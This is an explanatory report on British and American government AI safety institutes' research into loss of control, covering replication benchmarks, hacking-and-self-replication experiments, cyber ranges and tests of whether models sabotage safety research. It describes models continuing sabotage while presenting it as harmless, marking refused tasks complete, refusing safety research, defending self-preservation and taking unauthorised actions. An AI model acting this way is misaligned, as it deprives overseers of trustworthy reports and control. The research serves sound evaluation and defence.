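# Government AI safety institutes' research on misalignment and autonomous AI

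## What are government AI safety institutes, and what would count as a safeguard against loss of control?

Government AI safety institutes are public research bodies that test advanced AI systems and study the harm such systems could do. Britain founded the body now called the AI Security Institute (the UK institute) in November 2023, when it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced a counterpart that month, and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US centre) in 2025. Other governments followed, and their institutes now meet in an international network.

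Neither body licenses AI models. Their scientists examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, for several dangers: help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, crime, influence over people's beliefs, and loss of control, in which a system escapes the control of the people who run it. Unlike the other dangers, loss of control needs no malicious user, because the harm can start with the system's own behaviour.

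### Misalignment, loss of control and agents

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it acts against the goals or instructions of the people responsible for it. For example, a system told to cut a company's computing costs might switch off the logs that let staff see what it is doing, even though the staff would have forbidden it. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. If an engineer notices the missing logs and restores them that afternoon, the system was misaligned, but the company has not lost control of it. The company would lose control if the system could also hide what it had done, resist correction or keep running somewhere else.

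British officials have used the term "loss of control" without defining it. Sir Ken McCallum, head of the Security Service (MI5), raised the risk in his annual threat update in October 2025, referring to autonomous systems "which may evade human oversight and control", according to the House of Lords Library. In February 2026 an MP asked the technology department how it defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. The minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), gave no definition in his reply, *Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that models might behave in unintended or unforeseen ways and that many experts took seriously the possibility of this leading to loss of control. He added that the UK institute was studying the abilities that could help a system evade control and the tendency of models to take misaligned actions.

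Much of the worry concerns agents. A language model alone only produces text, so to make an agent, developers connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, through a program that testers call a scaffold. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses its next command. This repeats for many steps without a person directing each one. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that in late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour, and that by mid-2025 they completed over 40%.

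The two subjects in the minister's answer call for different tests. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, and a propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do when it has a choice. Autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself onto other computers and keeps the copies running without human help, shows how far the results can diverge. Success rates on the UK institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute nonetheless had no evidence, at the end of that period, of a model attempting to replicate spontaneously. Someone who heard only the first result would think escape imminent, and someone who heard only the second might think it impossible. (In 2026 the institute did report agents taking other kinds of action that nobody had sanctioned.)

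Both sorts of test can mislead. Capability tests tend to underestimate models, because testers who prompt a model clumsily or give it poor tools record less than it could do. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, acknowledges that its staff had "a long way to go" before they could claim to be near the ceiling that a determined user might reach. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Results can also come out too high if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks that they later score, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate. The main problem with propensity tests is evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use, and its good behaviour in the test is then weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

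### Origins, names and mandates

The UK institute began as the AI Safety Institute. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and an agreement with its US counterpart to test models jointly. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced its new direction to Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (2025). He argued that Britain could not have the prosperity it wanted from AI without mitigating the risks, and he put national security and protection from crime first. According to a ministerial letter that UK Parliament published, the institute was to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed, and a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

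The UK's AI Security Institute continued to study whether AI systems might act on their own after "safety" in its name was changed to "security". Within a month of the renaming, it published its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. In 2026 it still listed alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, with autonomy covering the ability of systems to copy themselves and evade attempts to control them. In July 2026 ministers announced that they would scrap the technology department and move AI policy, along with engagement with the institute, to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, as MLex reported in *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026).

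The American renaming was a sharper break. In June 2025 NIST (2025), the federal standards agency that houses the US centre, announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would reform the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at President Trump's direction. The Commerce Department's explanation, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new centre would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing. According to SSTI's summary of its tasks, it would also help write voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, and review foreign systems for their effect on US interests.

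The centre has since changed its name again. It still had its 2025 name in July 2026, when the UK institute published a joint assessment with it, but by the end of November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page of that name defines the centre's role with the 2025 sentence, with "commercial AI systems" changed to "commercial SI systems".

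That sentence covers testing, collaborative research and the "harnessing and securing" of commercial systems, but does not mention loss of control. The closest sign of official American interest in the subject is guidance NIST recently announced on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced systems.

The British mandate is more explicit, and it has widened. In a December 2025 written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2025) described the institute's role as building an evidence base on these risks so that government could understand them. The AI Security Institute's mission statement as of November 2026 still begins with scientific understanding, but it adds that staff "develop and test mitigations". On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four guardrails that he wants the G20 countries to agree. The first is that AI does what people want and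 that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting. In a letter to Burnham that day, the institute was less confident about the available methods. It found "significant limitations" in current safety techniques and "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", a passage carried by The Straits Times in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

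### Staff, money and access to models

In 2026 the UK institute listed more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Some of its leaders come from the companies whose models it tests, including Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, who previously led the governance team at OpenAI. The October 2026 budget added £120 million (AFP, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), nearly two years' funding at the existing rate. It also gave £40 million to a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026).

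The Associated Press, in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), put the US centre's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British figure. In both countries the money covers every risk the body studies, so less than these totals goes to loss of control.

Neither institute can do much without the developers, who keep their most capable models on their own servers and grant access by agreement. The US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a reference page with a machine-written summary. The UK institute works with both companies voluntarily and also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind (December 2025) and a partnership with Microsoft (May 2026). Developers often give testers access to a model before releasing it, as they did when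 the two institutes jointly examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 the following month.

Institutes that get access to a model before its release usually have little time to test it. In October 2024, the UK institute described a pilot scheme for working within this limit. It starts with automated tests, which take a few days. If those suggest a jump in a worrying ability, staff spend one or two weeks probing the model by hand. The institute brings in full teams of outside experts, for several weeks, only if there is a large jump or an alarming finding. A developer who hands over a model a week before launch therefore effectively limits how deep the examination can go.

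By late 2026 neither the British nor the American body had gained a legal power to demand access to models. On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed the lack of such a power among ten gaps in British law and noted that the British institute "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation, the committee wrote, does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the public and company assessments disagree. In September AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* had already relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. According to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government was "examining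 stronger legal protections" in October. At the end of November Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that a bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, had just reached the US Congress. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. But the Commission does so as a regulator enforcing a law, a different role from that of the British and American institutes.

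### Knowledge, testing capacity and safeguards

Testing an AI system does not in itself make it safer. In 2024 the UK institute also judged the science too young for its evaluations to certify that a model is safe. Assessing what the institutes have achieved against loss of control therefore requires asking what each result changed, and for whom.

A result counts as knowledge if people learn something about the risk from it. The rise from 5% to 60% on the replication tests is a clear example. Ministers and developers learned that an ability they had reason to fear was growing quickly, but every deployed model kept running as before.

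Testing capacity is the staff, tools, access and methods that let others find out whether a system is dangerous. The clearest example is Inspect, software that the UK institute wrote for its own evaluations and released publicly in spring 2024. A university group can use it to connect a model to tools, run it through a long task and grade the outcome without first building its own testing software.

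A safeguard is a measure in use on real systems that makes uncontrolled behaviour less likely or limits the damage when it happens. Some frontier companies run internal monitors, which automatically check what AI systems do inside the company. In July 2026 the UK institute published early lessons from attacking such monitors to see what gets past them. The safeguard here is the company's monitor. When the institute finds a weakness in it, that adds to knowledge, but the institute contributes to a safeguard only once the company fixes the monitor.

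So somebody has to adopt a finding, and the institutes seldom can because they lack legal powers. Usually a developer will adopt it. A legislature could do so instead. Narayan's answer of March 2026 included a promise to legislate where evidence showed serious gaps, in which case findings would affect deployed systems through the law. The institutes can act alone only on systems they run themselves, as the UK institute did when it tightened the security of its own test environment in the autumn of 2026.

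The UK institute mostly uses "safeguard" to mean a defence against misuse, such as the training and filters that make a model refuse to help someone plan a poisoning. In its best-known result on safeguards, the expert effort needed to break the defences for certain malicious requests rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. This is progress against malicious users, but filtering requests does little to stop an agent that oversteps while doing legitimate work. A defence counts as a safeguard against loss of control only if it also restrains the agent.

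The British government says the AI Security Institute's work "strengthens safeguards in real systems" and names agent behaviour as one area of improvement (*Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). That may well be true, but for the work to count as a safeguard under the definition used here, the government would have to identify a particular measure and a system that uses it, and give some evidence that the system is better controlled as a result.

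This standard would be unfair to bodies whose first duty is to inform governments if it gave no credit for knowledge. A government that does not know what AI systems can do is unlikely to choose the right safeguards. Work done for one purpose also often serves another. For example, a published set of replication tests measures the risk and lets other people measure it too. But the UK institute's mission now includes mitigations, and a new training method that looks promising in a paper does not protect anyone until a developer trains a model with it.

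## Can AI systems copy themselves and keep running without permission?

Staff can stop a misbehaving AI system by shutting down the machines it runs on, as long as they know which machines those are. A system that had copied itself onto other people's computers would take that option away from them. In its 2025 trends report the AI Security Institute therefore focused on autonomous replication as one of two abilities that could help a system evade control. (The other was sandbagging.)

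A language model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs it. Engineers routinely copy these files between computers, although a large model's file can take up 100 gigabytes or more. An agent would have to do this without permission and then keep the copy running.

### Four abilities and 86 tasks

In April 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, that measures this ability. Earlier studies had covered parts of the problem, such as whether an agent could move weights from one machine to another. *RepliBench*, the post that introduced the benchmark, describes how AISI staff tried to cover the rest.

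The institute adapted fault tree analysis, a method safety engineers use to trace an accident back through the events that would have to happen first. It asked what an agent would need to replicate outside the laboratory, and kept dividing each answer until the parts were small enough to test. The top level of the tree has four abilities.

| Ability | What the agent must do | Example task | Results in April 2025 |
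|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Acquire the money or computing power to run copies | Open an account with a cloud company, with simulated email and phone checks | Strong on computing power, mixed on raising money, no success on identity checks |
| Obtaining weights | Get the model's file out of a controlled environment | Move a set of weights to another server past security of varying strength | Trouble with the more realistic defences |
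| Replicating onto computers | Get a copy working on a new machine | Set up a copy that can then repeat the process | Weak |
| Persistence | Keep access to the new machines and stay out of human control | Build a system for directing several machines | Weak |

The tests of these four abilities are grouped into 20 task families, with 86 tasks in all (one sentence of the post gives 65, apparently a misprint). Each family contains versions of the same challenge, often at different levels of difficulty. In the weights family, for instance, the security around the file ranges from light to strong. Staff built the tasks in Inspect, the institute's testing software, and ran them in an isolated environment. Where they could, they simulated outside services such as payment companies and cloud providers.

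The institute tested the abilities separately and left realistic end-to-end tests for later. Releasing an agent onto the internet to see whether it would spread would be irresponsible, and a convincing simulation of the outside world, including security staff, is hard to build. Separate tests also let defenders see where a model gets stuck, which a single pass-or-fail trial would not.

The institute said it worried about ability in particular because experiments by Anthropic and others had already produced models that deceived people, disabled oversight or tried to copy out their own weights when the scenario gave them a reason to. It took this as a sign that models might be failing to replicate more for lack of skill than for lack of motive. But a model's behavior in a scenario that gives it a motive is weak evidence of what it would do in ordinary use.

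### What the models managed in 2025

The institute scored models with a measure it calls pass@10, the chance that a model completes a task at least once in ten attempts. This suits the danger, because one success is enough, even after nine failures. The measure is also generous. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@10 equals 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches 50% when *p* is only about 7%.

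The institute tested seven frontier models and charted the results of the best five. The strongest had a pass@10 (the chance of at least one success in ten attempts) above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when only the hardest version of each family counted. The institute wrote that the latest models could "reliably succeed at many of the core subtasks", but a pass@10 above 50% is not enough to show reliability, since a model that usually fails can reach it.

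Models did best when working with a well-defined interface. They could navigate a cloud company's website, choose a suitably sized server and handle cryptocurrency payments. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. All of them failed a simple version of the identity checks banks use to confirm that a customer is a real person. The institute expected this barrier to weaken soon, because developers had released better image generators since the tests. Models also had difficulty setting up a robust copy from scratch and keeping it running.

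Some of the failures had little to do with skill. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, or handed in incomplete work. Others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, or skipped a part that seemed ethically dubious. A low score can therefore mean that a model could not do the task or that it did not try. Refusal may be welcome in a deployed system, but it is poor evidence that the system lacks the ability.

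The rise from under 5% to over 60% in the December 2025 trends report compares the best model of early 2023 with two models of summer 2025. The comparison covers only 11 of the 20 families and uses a different measure from the one in April. The AI Security Institute ran each model on each task ten times and averaged the success rates, so 60% is the average success rate for a single attempt, which is much harder to reach than a pass@10 of 60%.

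The starting figure is less certain than the later one. The institute opened in November 2023, so it must have tested the early-2023 model after the fact, and it used later versions of some models released before 2025. Staff noted that this may have led them to underestimate the pace of improvement in places. They did not name the models and withheld details of dangerous tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. Still, the rise is too large for these limitations to explain away.

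The top five models of summer 2025 were uneven across the four abilities in much the same way as the models tested that spring. They were best at obtaining computing power and money, and they struggled to get copies running on new machines and to keep access to them. This is partly to be expected, because cloud companies want customers and make it easy to sign up, whereas an agent that tries to stay on a machine without permission has to avoid whoever looks after that machine.

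The institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to.

### From the parts to the whole

If replication requires four steps, an agent that fails any one of them cannot replicate. But an agent could pass a separate test of each step and still fail to combine them. AISI likewise claimed that models which cannot perform all the tasks probably cannot replicate, and it explicitly declined to claim that models which can perform them all would succeed.

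Developers can use evidence that a model is unable to do these tasks in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. The institute published a template for such "inability" arguments in November 2024, using cyber attacks as its subject. The argument is simple and strong while models fail badly, but it no longer holds once they stop failing.

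Some invented numbers show how far apart the parts and the whole can be. Suppose that an agent succeeds at obtaining resources in 90% of attempts, at obtaining weights in 90%, at getting a copy running in 40% and at persistence in 30%. If success at each step is independent of success at the others, the chance of completing all four is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.10

The four rates average about 63%, close to the headline figure for the best models of 2025. A model could therefore average more than 60% on separate tests but complete the whole chain only one time in ten.

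However, the steps are unlikely to be independent, so the estimate could be too high or too low. Each benchmark task begins from a clean start, but in a real attempt the agent has to deal with the results of its earlier mistakes. A badly set up copy is more likely to crash later, and an agent that draws attention while obtaining the weights will find it harder to hide afterwards. These effects would push the true figure below 10%.

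Other effects would raise the overall success rate. The steps require many of the same skills, so an agent that understands a network well enough to install a copy there is probably better than average at keeping it there. The four rates alone are consistent with any overall rate from zero to 30%, the rate for the weakest step.

Retries can raise the figure above even that limit. If the agent gets three independent tries at every step, its chances at the two weakest steps rise from 0.4 to about 0.78 and from 0.3 to about 0.66, and its chance of completing the chain rises from 0.10 to about 0.51. But an agent cannot always try again. It can go to another cloud company if one turns it away, but a security team that catches it on a machine will probably remove it and look for other copies.

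An agent's computing budget matters for the same reason. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported that raising the usual cap on this budget changes how capable an agent appears and how fast frontier AI seems to be improving. Better tools have a similar effect. In the trends report, the best scaffolds raised average success on a public set of software problems by almost 40% in late 2024. When an agent fails a test with a small budget and simple tools, the failure is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it seems.

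A more basic difficulty is that the institute's claim holds only "under the model we are considering", meaning its own picture of how replication would happen. A step may be necessary for one way of replicating but not for another. An agent that has to open accounts and pay its bills may well need to pass an identity check, but an agent that breaks into someone else's computer needs no account, so failing the check doesn't show whether it can replicate.

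### Tests of the whole chain in 2026

The AI Security Institute has not published new replication scores since December 2025, judging by the posts on its website as of late November 2026. It may well have newer unpublished scores, since it has said that it shared its results mainly with government and AI companies before it began publishing trends. The latest public scores are for models from summer 2025, and developers have since released several stronger generations.

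Researchers outside government have tested whether AI agents can complete the whole replication process by hacking into other computers. In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Palisade placed agents in a closed network and told them to find a vulnerable machine, break in, and install a working copy of a model along with the software that runs it. Previous experiments had given the agent access to the target machine from the start.

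In tests of whether AI agents could hack computers and copy themselves, GPT-5 never succeeded, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of runs, and the later GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model whose weights anyone can download, matched GPT-5.4 while running on a single graphics processor. In one demonstration, an agent installed a copy that broke into another machine and installed a further copy, and the chain continued across three machines.

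The experiment left out or softened some of the steps in RepliBench. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and cannot access their own weights, so Palisade had them install a copy of Qwen instead. The test therefore did not require them to steal their own weights, which developers' security is meant to prevent. The researchers had also planted the weaknesses that the agents exploited. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist not involved in the study, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that a company with even moderate monitoring would fare much better. He said that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous.

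O'Reilly's point about size holds for the largest models but is weaker for one like Qwen3.6-27B, whose file is perhaps half as large or less. His point about monitoring applies to all of them, because a test on a network without watchful staff cannot show whether a copy would survive if staff were watching. Palisade's results therefore provide the least evidence about persistence, which was one of the two weakest abilities in the institute's tests. The agents were also following instructions, so the results measure ability and do not show whether a model would copy itself unprompted.

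Anthropic's experiments of October 2026 came closer to directly comparing how models perform on individual steps of replication and on the whole sequence. The company tested whether models could spread through poorly protected, internet-connected household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, small by current standards, could complete the individual steps but struggled to get through the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger model with downloadable weights, and stronger models completed it in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some of the security. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, describes these results.

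Extrapolating from simplified tests, Anthropic warned that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, though it expected such copies to spread slowly. Even so, the two studies cast doubt on whether the institute's 2025 finding, that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, still holds. They show that models can combine the necessary steps when defences are weak. How often models could do so against good defences is unknown, and the public evidence includes no case of a model copying itself across the internet on its own initiative. Agents have acted on the internet without permission in other ways, in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber test in July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

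### Long tasks and AI research

An escaped agent would need to work for days or weeks and repair its own mistakes, so the AI Security Institute's tests of long tasks are relevant to persistence even when they don't involve copying. Its trends report estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete without human direction, measured by how long an expert would take, had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The report put the doubling time at roughly eight months at most. By May 2026 the institute was reporting that the doubling had become faster.

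The institute also tests whether agents can carry out simplified AI research and development. A system that did this well could speed up the creation of more capable systems, leaving testers less time to find out what each new one can do. The trends report includes a trend line for these tasks but very little about what they involve, and its detailed results are for software engineering.

A much longer test followed in December 2026. Agents must gain control of a protected research area in a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without any hints. Unlike the institute's earlier simulations, the network has no deliberately planted attack path. Two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run lasted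 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The agents formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, cheap enough for many retries.

Those hours of unassisted work suggest that endurance is now little obstacle to persistence. The test is weaker evidence that agents could hide, because Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no human defenders. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the agents a better starting position than the institute had intended, and the institute had disabled the models' safeguards. Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the result did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. An agent would have to do that to keep unauthorised copies running.

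The result also showed how quickly the institute's tests can stop being useful. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes the institute as saying that the test "was solved the first time we used it".

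## Do AI models sabotage safety research when they get the chance?

The replication tests measured models' capabilities. The UK institute has also studied how models tend to behave, and its most sustained work on this covers one situation, in which a model works as a research assistant on AI safety research inside an AI company. The institute's staff have repeatedly given models chances to sabotage that research and recorded what they did.

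### Why the institute chose safety research

AI companies already use their own models for research, and UK AISI expects them to do so more as the models improve. *Investigating models for misalignment*, a UK AISI post from November 2025, lists ways a misaligned assistant could exploit this. It could weaken a future model's safety guardrails, put subtle bugs into that model's oversight software, or poison its training data. An assistant might do this if it had learned to protect its own abilities, or those of its successors, even against its intended purpose.

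Suppose a company asks a model to write training examples that will make the next version easier to switch off. The model could write examples that look right but teach the lesson badly. The next version would then resist shutdown more than the company believes, and the company might give it the same kind of work. This sabotage takes far less skill than replication, because the model only has to do its assigned job slightly badly, without stealing weights or getting its own server.

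### A simulated research assistant

In November 2025, the institute announced its first results, which covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) later described the tests in full and added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.

They built on Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released as open source in 2025. Petri uses one model, the evaluator, to test another. The evaluator writes the messages that supposedly come from a human user, and when the tested model runs a command, the evaluator makes up the computer's reply. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach, for example after a refusal.

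Petri's simulations were often unconvincing because the evaluator invented suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake output. So the institute's researchers built a scaffold that imitates Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as the company might use it internally. To get the details right, they intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers.

In every scenario, the tested model had to improve, change or monitor the behaviour of an AI model, and could deliberately do the work badly. The researchers varied four factors.

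| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the research | A safety topic, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report its users to the authorities without good cause; or an ordinary goal, such as better mathematics |
| Method | For example, writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor to flag suspicious activity |
| Threat of replacement | The research changes the tested model itself, or a different model |
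| Autonomy | The tested model works alone, or helps a user step by step |

The researchers changed one factor at a time so they could see which one a model reacted to. They chose safety topics that had provoked unusual behaviour from Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of Opus 4.5, so the scenarios focused on subjects where problems seemed likely.

A language model graded the transcripts, using notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in each scenario. It flagged a small share as sabotage. People read a selection of the flagged transcripts and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the tested model had chosen a weaker approach for a defensible reason. Because they read only flagged transcripts, they could not have found sabotage that the grader missed. The researchers found the grader hard to tune because they had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune it on.

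### No sabotage, but many refusals

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. However, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to do the safety research, while Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 refused far less often.

The purpose of the research affected refusals most, and both models refused safety topics much more often than ordinary ones. Whether the research would change the tested model itself made no overall difference, which is some evidence that the models were not simply protecting themselves. Sometimes they objected to the research's aim, arguing for instance that a model's self-preservation can be valid and worth keeping. In other cases they wrote that an AI system should not help train itself, or should not make such broad changes, without human approval. Safety researchers might welcome the objections about human approval, but the defense of self-preservation is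 more worrying.

When Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 worked alone, they often refused a task by marking it as complete without attempting it. A supervisor who checked only whether the task was marked complete would not have noticed the refusal. After two or three automatic reminders, the models sometimes reconsidered and did the work.

Institute staff ran into refusals in their own work too. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format text describing these scenarios because doing so would assist research on deception. On another project, which involved altering transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use, Sonnet 4.5 helped only after a researcher wrote a file explaining why the research mattered. Opus 4.5 refused even with the file.

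A refusal is usually less dangerous than sabotage, because people can see it and give the work to someone else. But refusals weaken the finding that no model sabotaged anything, because a model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it.

### Carrying on with sabotage already under way

In April 2026, UK AISI published a larger round of tests in a paper by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, and a post of the same name. The tests covered four newer Claude models: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, and pre-release versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The suite now had 297 scenarios, and in all of them the model worked alone inside Claude Code itself.

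The researchers again found no model that sabotaged the research unprompted. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, so this time they attempted nearly all of the tasks they could have sabotaged. All four models sometimes finished only part of a task, which is harder to interpret because the cause could be reluctance, lack of skill or a misunderstanding.

If spontaneous sabotage is rare, testers may never see it, however many scenarios they write. Kirk and colleagues therefore added a continuation test, which starts the model partway through a sabotage attempt. A separate model generates a realistic record of an agent sabotaging its research. The researchers cut the record short and give it to the tested model as its own history. The record might show an agent deciding to hide a bad safety result and then deleting the file. The tested model can restore the file and tell someone,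 or it can continue the deception.

Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Opus 4.7 in none, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. The researchers also compared each model's output with its reasoning, the text that a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage and the history included reasoning about it, the model reasoned about sabotage but presented the work as harmless in 65% of cases. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 the figure was 5–8%. The institute could not explain the difference. A company supervisor could have caught such sabotage by reading Mythos Preview's reasoning, but would usually have missed it by reading only the model's reports.

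The test's relevance to real risk depends on whether a model would ever be in a position to continue sabotage already under way. This could happen if several models shared a research project and one took over another's unfinished work. The test may also be useful as a warning sign, since a model that readily continues sabotage may be more likely to start it in untested situations. The institute says the nature of that link is unclear. Language models are trained to continue text, so a model may follow the pattern of earlier actions without adopting the goal behind them.

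A model might also notice that it did not write the earlier steps and treat them as someone else's fiction. Kirk and colleagues call this prefill awareness and found little of it in any of the four models, so the 7% is hard to dismiss on that basis.

### Results for newer models

Later results have appeared in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, reproduces the institute's findings word for word. The institute also reran its tests on four earlier models for comparison.

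| Model | Continued sabotage, April 2026 | Continued sabotage, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | not reported |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | not reported |
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 1.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | not tested | 0.8% |
| Mythos 5 | not tested | 13.6% |
| Opus 5 | not tested | 0.1% |

In a July test that gave models a sabotage attempt already under way, Mythos 5 continued the sabotage in 13.6% of samples, about 100 times the rate for Opus 5, which did so in 2 of 1,482. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded from an earlier round, published by Anthropic in June, that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely to compromise safety research than older versions. Out of context, that conclusion could suggest that Mythos 5 sabotaged research on its own initiative.

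The two models tested in both rounds show how much the rates depend on the test. Mythos Preview's rate fell to a quarter of its earlier level, while Opus 4.7 went from never continuing to occasionally continuing. Between the rounds, the institute adopted new methods to make the simulations more realistic, and in July it tested the released versions of these models instead of pre-release ones. Comparisons within a round are therefore more reliable than comparisons between rounds. In the July round, Mythos 5's rate was eight times that of the next highest model.

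In July, the rates of mismatch between reasoning and output were 15.6% for Mythos 5, 5.0% for Mythos Preview and 1.6% for Opus 5. These rates must cover more than the runs in which a model continued the sabotage, because Opus 5 did so only twice and 1.6% cannot be a share of two cases. The 5.0% is therefore not comparable with April's 65% and does not show that the problem had nearly vanished.

Partial refusals also persisted, ranging from 7.2% of cases for Mythos 5 to 18.1% for Opus 4.7, which had almost never refused outright in April. Opus 5 did not sabotage any research unprompted.

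If continuing sabotage predicts starting trouble, Mythos 5 is the model to watch. It was involved in 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions in the institute's cyber testing incident that July, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. One match proves little, especially since breaking into other people's systems during a cyber test is different from sabotaging research.

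No comparable public result exists for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 1 September, lists no section on alignment testing by the institute in its contents, which fits the reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists no posts on research sabotage between April and late November 2026. Almost all the published evidence is about one company's models. The only exception is GPT-5, and the institute could not read its full reasoning.

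### Can models tell that they are being tested?

All these results are open to doubt because the models may have recognized that they were being tested. Needham and colleagues introduced the term "evaluation awareness" for this problem in 2025, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). At least one outside evaluator has declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model's output so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

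One of the institute's two measures of evaluation awareness is how often a model raises the possibility that it is being tested without being asked. A language model searches the transcripts for such remarks, and people check what it flags. The count includes even passing or hypothetical remarks, after which a model often carries on as if the situation were real.

In the 2025 tests, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. The rates for a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%, and Opus 4.1's were generally lower still. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but most of its reasoning was hidden from the institute. In the April 2026 tests, the rate was 17–21% for some models, and Opus 4.7's was notably high. In July's more realistic simulations, Opus 5 mentioned a possible test in 9.8% of the ordinary scenarios and 2.8%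 of the continuation tests.

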